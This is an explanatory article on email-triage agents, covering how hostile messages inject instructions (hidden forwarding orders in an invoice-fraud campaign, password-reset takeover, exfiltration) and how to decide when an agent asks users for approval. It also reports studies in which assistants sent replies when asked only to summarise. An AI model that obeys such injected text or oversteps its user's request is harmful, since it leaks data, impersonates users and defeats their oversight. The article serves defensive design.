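# User confirmation and automation in email agents that act for their users

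## What an email-triage agent does and how a message can misdirect it

An email-triage agent is a language model with tools for a person's mailbox. It sorts incoming mail and, depending on the tools, may also label, archive, delete, forward or answer messages for the user. This can save time because much of the mail in a working mailbox needs a decision but little thought. However, anyone who knows the address can send text that the model will read, so a hostile message can steer it, and the model also makes mistakes without being attacked. A developer can limit the damage by making the agent ask the user before it acts, but each question uses some of the time the agent saves. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the agent can do to a mailbox and how easily a stranger can redirect it.

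### From the inbox to an action

For example, a conference organiser might email to ask whether the user will still speak on Thursday. The agent consists of a language model and a conventional program around it, and the program acts first. When the mail service notifies it of a new message, the program fetches the message with an access token, a digital key that the user granted when setting up the agent. The program receives the raw message: sender, subject, date, attachments and a body, usually in HTML, the formatting language of web pages. The body can contain text that no mail program displays.

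Next, the program joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request ("sort my new mail and answer anything routine"), a description of each tool and the organiser's message into one long text, which is the model's input, or context. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), email assistants routinely add the message to the context before the model reasons about it or uses any tool.

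The model's output may then include a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its settings. Here the first call might search for earlier mail about the conference. The model cannot access the mailbox directly, so the program extracts the call and passes it to the mail service, which checks that the token permits the operation and carries it out. The program adds the result, perhaps an old thread in which the user accepted the invitation, to the context, and the cycle repeats. Later calls may create a draft, then send it, then label the thread. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

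The mail service checks only the token, so a reply that would horrify the user passes as easily as one the user wanted. But ordinary code runs between the model's output and the request to the mail service. A developer can add an approval request there, which asks the user to allow or deny the action before it runs.

### What the tools can do

Most mail agents use the same few tools. These can be sorted fairly well by whether the user can undo a tool's effect and whether that effect reaches outside the mailbox.

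| Tool | Can the user undo it? | Does the effect leave the mailbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Search, read | Nothing changes, so there is nothing to undo | No, but the text enters the model's context |
| Label | Yes | No |
| Archive | Yes | No |
| Draft | Yes | Not until someone sends it |
| Delete | Usually for some weeks, from the trash folder | No |
| Send, reply, forward | No | Yes |
| Create a filter | The rule itself, yes; what it has already done, only in part | Yes, if the rule forwards mail |

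Sending is clearly high-risk and labeling and drafting are clearly low-risk, but other actions are harder to classify. Reading changes nothing, yet most leaks begin with it, because a later message can include whatever an earlier search retrieved. Once the agent creates a filter, the mail service applies it to every future message without involving a model. If the filter forwards bank mail to an outside address, it continues to do so after the user uninstalls the agent.

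Users also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. If the agent archives a message on Thursday about a Friday deadline, the user can easily recover it on Monday, but by then the deadline has passed.

### Why mail can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text in an email or other content that makes an agent do what the text's author wants instead of what the user wants. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form's input runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because its context is a single sequence, which includes the labels that mark some text as the user's request and other text as mail. Training gives a model a strong tendency to favour the developer and the user over a stranger's email, but that tendency can fail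 on wording the training did not cover.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) also attributes the weakness to the model's inability to reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content, which for a mail agent is anything that someone other than the user could have written. According to the paper, an injected instruction can change which tool the model chooses, the values it passes to that tool, and how it interprets earlier results. In the conference example, a hostile line could make the agent forward a message it should have labeled, or change the recipient's address in a reply the user wanted. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, says on its product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* that nobody can currently prevent this fully.

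Better separation of instructions from data would help against crude attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that it cannot solve the whole problem, because legitimate emails often contain statements that should change what the agent does. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no disguised command, but the right response depends on whether the department head really approved the refund. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

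One test of this point used 4,200 pairs of work emails, written so that the two emails in a pair differed in only one clause. One version claimed an authority that the user had never given, such as a company policy that pre-authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. The other made a neutral remark, for instance that an automatic reply would be fine. Two classifiers that Meta built to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These classifiers look for the vocabulary of attacks, which the emails did not contain, so the result is less damning than the scores suggest. It does show the limit of judging a message by its text alone.

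The second half of the experiment is more relevant to ordinary use. The researchers asked an assistant built on the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B only for a summary, so it should have sent no replies. It sent one in 54.0% of cases when the email falsely claimed authority and in 49.8% when the email made no such claim, a difference of about four percentage points. Nearly all of the unwanted mail was overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, and would have gone out without an attacker. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the developer's instructions in the test allowed some action when it seemed appropriate, so the exact rates will not carry over to current products, though the mixture of causes probably will.

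Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer an informal impossibility argument. Suppose a fixed rule decides whether the agent acts on a claim in an email. An attacker can falsely make any claim that would justify the action if it were true, and the agent sees the same text either way. The rule must therefore either let the attack through or block the honest sender. The argument holds only if the agent has no evidence beyond the message. In the refund case, the agent could settle the matter by checking the expense system or asking the user, who may well have been in the room when the department head agreed. The best reason to ask users is that they often know things about their mail that the mail does not contain.

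### What an outsider can do and wants to do

An attacker needs only to send the user a message, because the agent fetches it and places it in the context by itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for an email and calendar assistant, describing who might attack it, how and why. It leaves out the user, who already has every privilege the assistant has and would gain nothing by tricking it. The attacker is a third party who can only send the user emails or calendar invitations, with any text, images and attachments. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) makes the same assumption and specifies that the attacker cannot see the model's internals or the application's design.

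Beurer-Kellner and colleagues name three goals for an attacker. The first is exfiltration, which means sending private data, such as plans for an unannounced project, to someone who should not have it. The second is to send mail as the user or add the attacker's content to mail the user is already sending. A request to approve a security change is far more persuasive when it comes from a coworker's real address than when it is forged. The third is to hide messages from the user, by deleting a time-sensitive one or moving it to a folder the user seldom opens.

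These goals require different tools from the table. Exfiltration needs a harmless-looking read followed by a send, while impersonation needs only the send. Hiding needs neither, only actions that stay in the mailbox and that the user could in principle reverse. A developer who guards only irreversible, outward actions would therefore not prevent hiding. Checking only mail sent outside the user's organisation is also unsafe. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, this would stop data from leaving but would not stop the message to the coworker.

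An attack can also work through an action the user requested. If the user asks the agent to reply to an outside sender, the injected text can influence the content of the reply, while the agent appears to the user to be doing exactly what it was told.

Someone who can steer a mail agent may also be able to take over the user's other accounts, because most online services treat access to a mailbox as proof of identity. When a person forgets a password, the service emails a link or a short code to the address on file, and whoever uses it first chooses the new password. An attacker can request a reset at the user's online shop, cloud storage or payroll site and have the agent forward the message. If the agent can also delete mail, the user may never see the warning that usually follows a password change. Accounts with a second check outside email, such as a hardware key, are much better protected.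 Many accounts have no such check, and an agent that can read and send mail has nearly everything needed to log in to them.

### How often attacks succeed

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of mail agents so far. They developed an email-specific attack method, compared it with older ones under controlled conditions, and then tried only the new method on working applications.

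The controlled part used agents built on four popular open-source frameworks and six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker had four goals: to obtain private mail, send phishing messages to the user's contacts, make the agent give the user false information, and clutter or delete mail. The researchers tested each model 20 times on each goal, for 480 trials in total. They counted an attack as successful only when they could observe its effect, such as the private message arriving in the attacker's account.

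The attack succeeded in 353 trials, an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal) of 73.54%. It succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 57.5%, and most often against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85%. Four simple templates of the kind that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions had success rates between 4.58% and 8.13%. The best of the older automated methods, which refine a message over many rounds against a test model, reached 33.13%.

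The rate differed less between goals than one might expect. It was 67.5% for sending phishing mail and 79.17% for feeding the user false information. The second goal requires no change to the mailbox. The agent reads a message and gives a false account of it, which does not trigger an approval step that guards only sending and deleting.

The low success rates for the templates explain how a vendor can test an agent and wrongly conclude that it is nearly immune. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found the same gap with a different method. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against their email assistant less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that adjusted its claims to the situation succeeded 96.7% of the time. Models have learned to resist well-known attacks, so a low success rate for those attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist one written specifically for it.

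Wu and colleagues found that in the recorded reasoning of all 353 successful trials, the model treated the attacker's action as a step it had to complete before it could proceed with the user's task. An agent that reasons this way would presumably describe the action to the user in the same terms. The 127 failures occurred most often because the model did not accept the message's reasoning (48 trials). The model refused outright in 16 trials and asked for confirmation or further authorisation in 12.

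For the second part, the researchers gathered 63 applications that connect a language model to a real mailbox. About nine in ten of these act without asking the user. The researchers ran every application on Gmail with each of the six models, then ran the compatible ones on ten mail services with GPT-5.2, for a total of 870 combinations. In each case they tried to extract private mail from test accounts with invented contents. The attack succeeded at least once against every combination, and the first success took fewer than two attempts on average.

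"All 63" is a weaker result than a 100% success rate, because the researchers kept trying until something worked. The difference matters less for email than it would elsewhere, since sending a second message is free. The choice of applications matters more. The team found them through GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, so the result applies most directly to that part of the market and less to the assistants that large mail providers build into their own services. Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors, of whom 22 acknowledged them. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The flaws listed there had not been fixed when the paper appeared.

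### Injection in real mail

Until recently, criminals who hid instructions in email mostly aimed them at security filters rather than at agents. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote in June that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real mail tried to get a malicious message past these filters. An example in Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* contained no instructions for an agent, only a block of text pasted from an unrelated newsletter to make the message look harmless to a filter.

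By October, the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to work on both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Later that month, a campaign targeted agents that can act. Sublime Security's *Email security beyond the inbound threat* reports that its invoice-fraud emails contained invisible instructions for AI agents to forward the invoice to accounts payable.

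Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes the campaign in more detail. Sublime observed it on 22 October 2026. The visible part was a familiar fraud: an invoice for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company, a made-up email thread, a sender posing as the target company's chief executive or co-founder, and a 10% discount about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers. The hidden part was an instruction for the agent to forward the message and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the target company. If an agent complied, the payments staff would receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox, and the controller might never have looked at it.

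Forwarding an invoice to accounts payable is also a routine task for a mail agent in a finance department. No data leaves the company, so a rule that flags outside recipients would have let the message through, much as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had warned the year before. Trent reports that when Sublime tested the messages on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report it. No one knows how often agents in actual use comply with such messages. Sublime also sells a product to protect against them, so claims about how common they are call for some caution.

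A developer could have the agent ask before every forward, which would have given the controller a chance to stop this one. But the controller would also have to approve forwarding every genuine invoice, perhaps dozens a day, with each request looking much like the last. The developer therefore has to decide which of the agent's actions should wait for the user.

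## When asking the user is worth its cost

Asking the user for approval is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes plus the useful work it blocks by mistake. Two mail systems from the 1990s set out the main approaches to this trade-off. Maxims acted when a confidence score was high enough. LookOut also weighed how good or bad each outcome would be for the user.

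### Two early mail agents

Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab built Maxims to work with the mail program Eudora. According to MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995), Maxims could rank messages by sender and select which to archive, forward or delete. Once trained, it showed a recommended action in an added column.

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes how the group's agents learned. Each time the user handled a message, the agent stored the user's action with a description of the message, such as its sender, recipients and subject keywords. When a new message arrived, the agent found the few stored cases most like it and predicted the action that scored best among them. It also calculated a confidence score, which was high when the closest cases resembled the new message and the user had handled them the same way.

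Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could check. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could choose a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

*Collaborative Interface Agents* (1994) reports a test on the real mail of two graduate students, about 100 messages each over three days. With the tell-me threshold at 0.1, a new agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently had a suggestion.

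An agent with a low confidence score may also stay silent when a question would help. Fleming and Cohen (1998), in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who files all mail from David Fleming in one folder and all mail about the hockey pool in another. When David Fleming writes about the hockey pool, the two folders get nearly equal scores. Maxims would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that it hadn't acted. Yet the user could choose the right folder in a second if asked, and the answer could become a standing rule for later messages.

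Fleming and Cohen therefore added a "bother threshold". Their agent would ask about an unclear case only if a separate score exceeded this threshold, and the score depended partly on how often the agent had recently bothered the user. Less pressing questions went into a "question box" that the user could open at any time.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped users schedule meetings mentioned in their email. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which option had the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

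Without the option to ask the user, there are four outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility *u*, where *A* means the system acts, *G* means the user has the goal in question, and ¬ means "not".

| | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | *u*(*A*, *G*) | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) |
| System does nothing | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) |

If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

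Acting: *p* *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)

Doing nothing: *p* *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

The threshold probability *p*\* is the value of *p* at which the two are equal. To find it, let *b* be the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*). Let *L* be the loss from acting when the user does not want it, *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*). Setting the two expected utilities equal gives *p*\* *b* = (1 − *p*\*) *L*, and therefore:

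*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *b*)

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when *p* is above 90%. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold *p*\*, and that a missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it.

Asking is a middle option between acting and doing nothing. Asking someone who does not want the service usually does less harm than acting, but asking someone who does want it is worth less than simply providing it. Horvitz therefore replaces the single threshold with two. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Maxims has a similar arrangement, but Horvitz's thresholds follow from the stakes. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds directly,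 which, as Horvitz points out, implies a judgement about what the outcomes are worth.

LookOut's mistakes did little harm, since at worst the user had to close an unwanted calendar window and nothing left the computer. An email-triage agent can send a message to a stranger, and the user may approve it without noticing what is wrong. A rule for when such an agent should ask has to account for the user's own errors.

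### A rule for acting, asking or leaving the task

The rule uses six quantities. The values of *p* and *b* below are illustrative, while those of *c*, *d* and *f* are based on an experiment in which people judged an agent's approval requests. Costs and benefits are in minutes of the user's time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the user wants the proposed action | 0.98 |
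| *b* | Benefit of the action if the user wants it | 3 |
| *L* | Loss from the action if the user does not want it | Varies |
| *c* | Cost of one approval request | 0.13 (about 8 seconds) |
| *d* | Share of unwanted actions that the user denies | 0.6 |
| *f* | Share of wanted actions that the user denies by mistake | 0.06 |

If the agent leaves the task to the user, nothing is gained or lost, so the value is 0. The other two options have these expected values:

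Acting: *pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Asking: *p*(1 − *f*)*b* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Asking keeps most of the benefit, because the user allows most wanted actions. It removes only part of the loss, because the user misses some unwanted ones. Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking shows that asking is better when:

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c* + *pfb*

Asking the user is worth its cost when the average harm the request prevents is greater than the cost of the request plus the average benefit lost when the user denies something useful.

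With the example values, acting is worth 2.94 − 0.02*L* minutes and asking is worth about 2.63 − 0.008*L*. The agent should therefore act without asking if the loss from a mistake is less than about 26 minutes, ask if it is between about 26 and 329 minutes, and leave the task to the user if it is greater.

Without the option to ask, the agent should act whenever *L* is below 147 minutes. When *L* is between 26 and 147 minutes, asking for approval makes a worthwhile action safer. At 100 minutes, for example, acting is worth 0.9 minutes on average and asking is worth 1.8. When *L* is between 147 and 329 minutes, asking lets the agent help with tasks it should otherwise leave alone.

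For a given loss, the same formulas give two probability thresholds like Horvitz's. If a mistake would lose the user 100 minutes, the agent should ask when *p* is between about 93.7% and 99.5%. A developer can seldom estimate *p* well enough to tell whether a single email falls in this narrow range. *L* is easier to judge, at least roughly, from the kind of action and the recipient. A developer will therefore probably sort actions by how much harm they could do and use the model's confidence only for finer distinctions.

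Asking is never the best option when the question takes longer than the action saves, however large the loss from a mistake. Suppose archiving a newsletter saves the user six seconds (*b* = 0.1) and the question takes eight. The agent should archive the message without asking if a mistake would take up less than about five minutes of the user's time, and otherwise leave it in the inbox. Asking once about all future issues could still be worthwhile, because one answer can cover 50 of them. Fleming and Cohen's proposal to turn answers into rules has the same advantage.

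The invoice fraud of October 2026 is a case where the loss is very large but the agent's action is nearly always wanted. Suppose the controller's time is worth a dollar a minute, one forwarded invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the payments staff would stop half of the frauds anyway. The fraudulent invoice came to about $79,000 after its discount, so *L* is about 39,600 minutes. With the other values unchanged, forwarding every invoice without asking loses an average of about one minute per invoice, while asking gains about 1.1 minutes. The agent is therefore a net benefit even if it asks about every invoice and the controller misses 40% of the frauds. This result depends on the assumed rate of fraud.

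### How trivial questions weaken important ones

The example so far treats *d* as fixed, but it depends on how many requests the user sees. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate, lowers *d*. With everything else unchanged, the best choice changes with *d* as follows.

| *d* | Act if *L* is below | Ask if *L* is between | Leave to the user if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
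| 0.9 | 17 | 17 and 1,317 | 1,317 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 26 and 329 | 329 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 51 and 188 | 188 |
| 0.1 | 147 | Never | 147 |

The range in which asking makes sense shrinks from both ends as the user catches fewer unwanted actions, and it disappears once the user catches only about one in ten. The approval step then takes time and blocks some wanted actions without preventing enough harm to justify either. If the user allows everything, both *d* and *f* are zero and asking only delays the action. A developer who looks only at how often users deny requests could then wrongly conclude that the agent makes no errors.

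An agent that asks about everything therefore makes its important questions less useful. Suppose an agent proposes 40 actions a day, and a mistake would lose the user 5 minutes in 38 of them and 200 minutes in the other two. If the agent asks only about the two serious actions and *d* stays at 0.6, each request is worth about one minute more than leaving the task to the user. If it asks about all 40, and assuming *d* then falls to 0.3, each request about a serious action is worth slightly less than leaving the task to the user. The agent's total benefit drops from about 110 minutes a day to about 97.

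Most of that drop comes from the 38 unnecessary requests themselves. But the rule for a single action misses the rest, because it counts only the cost of the request in front of the user. A developer can correct this with a further term:

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c* + *pfb* + *e*

The term *e* is the loss this request causes by making the user less attentive to other requests. In the example, each trivial request lowers *d* by about 0.008. Across the two serious requests, this causes a loss of about 0.06 minutes, roughly half the direct cost *c*. Because *e* is larger for an agent with more serious actions to protect, an agent that can send payments should ask fewer trivial questions than one that can only manage newsletters.

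### What an action saves and what a question costs

The benefit *b* varies widely between mail tasks. *How to Cope with ...*, a guide that uses the Eudora 4 mail program for its examples, gives average times of about four minutes to write a message and about half a minute to read one. These figures are old, and people now write many short replies on phones, but the ratio still suggests that an agent that writes and sends a reply can save minutes, while one that only spares the user from reading a message saves seconds. The three minutes in the worked example are therefore realistic for a reply the user would otherwise have written from scratch, but much too high for applying a label.

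Acting should also be compared with what the agent can do without acting. If it has already prepared a draft, the user no longer needs four minutes to reply, so sending the draft automatically saves only the time to read it and press send. With *b* at half a minute, the agent should ask only when a mistake would lose the user between about 13 and 41 minutes.

Suggestions alone may bring a large part of the total benefit. Faulring, Myers and colleagues, in *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload* (2010), tested a set of agents called RADAR on novices overloaded with email tasks. With the agents' help, the novices scored 37% better overall and made a quarter as many errors. One agent learned the order in which experts did their tasks and suggested a schedule to other people. Because the test used novices, it doesn't show how many minutes an agent would save someone who knows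 their own inbox. It does suggest that part of the time an agent saves comes from telling the user what to do next, which needs no approval.

In the rule, *b* is the time saved by one kind of action. A developer can estimate it from records of how long users take to do that action themselves. Measurements of total time spent on email would not give its value either, because they average over thousands of messages, many of which the user would have ignored.

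Eight seconds is a plausible time to read and answer a short request, but it leaves out the cost of notifying the user and the cost of waiting for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats these and the cost of the answer itself as three separate costs. In its model, time is divided into periods and the person is available in each with probability *a*. An agent that can do nothing else waits 1/*a* periods on average, or ten periods if the user looks at its questions in one period out of ten.

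Waiting does no harm when a message can be archived tomorrow, but it can matter for a reply. If the delay does harm equivalent to half a minute on average, *c* in the worked example rises from 0.13 to 0.63. Asking is then best only between 67 and 267 minutes, and the agent should do much more without asking. If an offer expires overnight, waiting could eliminate the whole benefit, making asking no better than leaving the task to the user.

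How much a request disrupts the user depends on when it comes. Horvitz's group measured how long LookOut's users looked at a message before they opened the calendar themselves. Users took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. A request about a message the user has just read is probably less disruptive than the same request in the middle of other work, because the user does not have to recall the context. The question box avoids interruptions altogether, but the wait is longer.

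Pointless questions also seem to tire users more than useful ones of the same length. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. A question had low value if, for example, the user had already answered it or the agent could have looked up the answer. In the 60 pairs where both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators judged the one with less valuable questions more tiring 73.6% of the time, excluding ties. They judged the one with longer questions more tiring only 56.7% of the time, which is close to chance. The annotators only read the conversations, so this is indirect evidence of fatigue, but it is still a reason to remove avoidable questions before shortening the rest.

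### Choosing which questions to ask

An approval request only lets the user approve or reject an action, but an agent can also ask what the user wants. For example, a conference organiser may offer two slots, and the agent needs to know which one to accept. Decision theory has a general measure of how useful such a question is, called the value of information. It is the expected value of the best choice after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best choice now.

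Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this into a language-model agent. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities given each one. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise acts. The rule derived above is a special case. If the agent would otherwise act, an approval request is worth (1 − *p*)*dL* − *pfb*, and asking is worthwhile when this exceeds *c*.

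Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. It matched or beat the best of several manually tuned methods in 18 of 20 conditions. Unlike Maxims, it doesn't require users to find the right confidence threshold for each task. The agent also asked more questions when a correct answer was worth more, even though the penalty per question stayed the same.

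The method did worst when the penalty for each question was high. In a test that mixed animal guessing and medical diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by asking nothing. The method depends on good probability estimates, and Dong and colleagues found the models' estimates less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. The experiments also applied the same penalty to every question, however many the agent had already asked, so they do not capture approval fatigue.

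A simpler approach is to limit the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested such a limit, which they call an interruption budget, on eight models in customer-service and shopping tasks, again with simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. They measured the demand on users' attention by counting each question and adding a penalty if it was hard to read or not worth asking.

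| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

These budgets preserved 86–94% of the total task score, but that figure overstates how much of the benefit of asking they kept, because agents earned much of the score without asking anything. The table's last column is more useful because it counts only what questions added. By this measure, a single question adds a lot for the attention it takes, but stopping there gives up half the benefit. Questions beyond the third added roughly half as much per unit of attention as the average question.

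Telling agents to ask sparingly did not work as well as setting a limit, and reduced attention cost by only 16%. A version of Dong and colleagues' method, adapted to these tasks, did not reduce it at all. In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues gave the adapted method the same budget as an ordinary agent, and it chose less valuable questions and scored lower. This test was harder than the original experiments, which fixed the possible actions and questions in advance. Email is more like the harder test, so developers should not rely on a model's estimate of a question's value to limit the number of questions.

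Results varied more between models than between methods. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. It may therefore make sense to let better models ask more questions, since their questions are more often worth answering. Checking each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said reduced demands on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss in score. Without the record, the same check removed good and bad questions alike.

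A budget for clarifying questions should not apply to required approvals. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that an organisation's policy demands, and their agents proceed without further questions once the budget is gone. If a mail agent's budget also covered approval requests, an attacker could use it up with a few harmless messages that each provoke a question, then send the real attack when the agent can no longer ask for approval. An action that needs approval should wait if no requests remain.

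An agent can often look for the answer itself before asking the user, as in the travel-refund example. Wang and colleagues model the choice between searching and asking for agents that share one person's attention. In their model, it can be better for an agent with other work to ask at once, because it can continue that work while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do has more reason to search first.

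In one example, doing an extra unit of unrelated work raised the probability that the person had to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, but it was still the better policy. An email-triage agent nearly always has other messages to sort, so it should probably queue its questions early and withdraw any that are answered by later mail.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no fixed score for each question can always put a queue in the best order. The best question to answer first may change when a third one arrives, even if the first two stay the same. Their method compares questions in pairs, and on 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks it reduced total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The tests use assumed costs and probabilities, and the model treats every answer as correct. The improvement would be smaller for a tired user who approves whatever is at the top of the list.

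### When an attacker chooses the action

The most serious objection to all of these calculations is that they treat *p* as a frequency. If the user wanted 98 of the last 100 replies that the agent proposed, 0.98 is a reasonable estimate for the next one. This works for the agent's own mistakes, because a developer can measure how often they occur. But an attacker chooses the action, the wording and the time, and will favor actions that the agent takes without asking. When an action is prompted by an attacker's message, the probability that the user wants it is close to zero, even if the average for ordinary mail is high.

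In the invoice example, asking was the best option when one forwarded invoice in 10,000 was fraudulent. If the rate rises above about one in 5,900, the controller is better off handling every invoice without the agent. No company knows its rate that precisely, and the rate will not stay constant, because criminals who learn that an agent forwards invoices have a reason to send more fraudulent ones.

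An attacker can influence the other quantities too. A low *L* for archiving is reasonable on average, but not when the message is a warning that someone has changed the user's password. The 60% of unwanted actions that users catch may include obvious mistakes, while an attacker will try to make the request look routine. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the user independently catches each attempt with probability 0.6, at least one of five attempts gets through 92% of the time. A user may become more careful after noticing one attack, but not necessarily after allowing 30 ordinary requests.

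A larger penalty for unauthorised actions still leaves an agent open to manipulation if it weighs the penalty against an estimated benefit, because the attacker writes the text from which the agent estimates that benefit. If forwarding a confidential file carries a penalty of 1,000 minutes, the attacker can claim in an email that the recipient needs the file today to save a contract worth far more.

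*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the better answer by treating authorisation as a hard constraint. In its framework, the agent first removes every action the user has not authorised and then compares the expected values of the rest. A separate record lists what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. This record changes only when the system has verified that the user gave, altered or withdrew consent. If the agent does not know whether it has permission for an action, it may ask the user but may not take the action.

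The record does not change when the agent becomes more certain of what the user would like. Even if the user has approved fifty forwards, the agent is not authorised to send the next one unless the user has agreed to a standing rule. Maxims, by contrast, acted once its confidence in a habit passed the do-it threshold. That was reasonable for filing mailing-list messages, but an attacker could exploit the same mechanism by imitating messages that the user usually approves.

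Tang and colleagues add a second constraint, which excludes any action whose estimated probability of severe harm is too high. This helps against ordinary mistakes but is weaker against an attacker, because the estimate again depends on what the agent has read. The authorisation record does not have this weakness if ordinary code maintains it and the model cannot write to it. A developer can also withhold permission altogether for actions that the user never needs.

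A hard constraint reduces the number of actions an attacker can make the agent take, but it does not make the authorised ones safe. If a controller has authorised the agent to forward invoices to accounts payable, that permission also covers fraudulent invoices. The cost rule therefore remains useful for deciding which authorised actions the agent should still ask the user about.

A click on "allow" can count as the user's consent if the system received it from the user and the user could see exactly what the agent was about to do. An email that says "approved, go ahead" does not count, because anyone could have written it.

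## How an approval step works and what it must show

An approval step can fail even when the user answers every request, because an agent that writes its own approval requests can describe one email and send another. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires that an attacker who controls the agent be unable to produce the approval, and that the approval cover exactly the action that runs.

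### From proposal to action

When a user asks the agent to email a weekly report to their boss, the email goes out only after five stages, and a failure at any of them can make the others useless.

| Stage | What it must guarantee |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a call | The agent has no other way to take the action |
| Code outside the model holds the call | Nothing runs without an answer |
| A card shows the call to the user | Trusted code writes the card from the call itself, and different calls look different |
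| The user answers | Nobody else, including the agent, can give the answer |
| The call runs | Exactly the call on the card runs, and only once |

The agent first proposes a call to the send tool, with values for the recipient, subject, body and attachment. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built to test their ideas, the agent has an access token only for a gateway, a program on a separate machine that keeps the mail service's credentials. An agent with its own mail token could send the message without going through the gateway.

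The gateway converts the call to a standard form. For example, it lowercases email addresses, collects the recipients from every field, and rejects any setting the tool does not define. It then computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. A policy determines whether the gateway allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If the gateway asks the user, the agent receives only a reference number and has to wait.

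*Exec approvals* describes a similar approval step in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, for commands the agent runs on the user's computer. If a command needs approval and OpenClaw cannot reach anyone, it denies the command by default.

Next, the gateway writes a card from the stored call and shows it on the user's phone. The user approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on the phone, which signs a code that includes the digest. The agent cannot produce this signature. A "yes" typed in the agent's chat window is much weaker, because anyone who can write in the chat can type it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case in which an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the outsider who had requested the reset answered. Email is an equally poor channel for approving a mail agent's actions, because the agent can also read an approval link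 sent to the user's mailbox.

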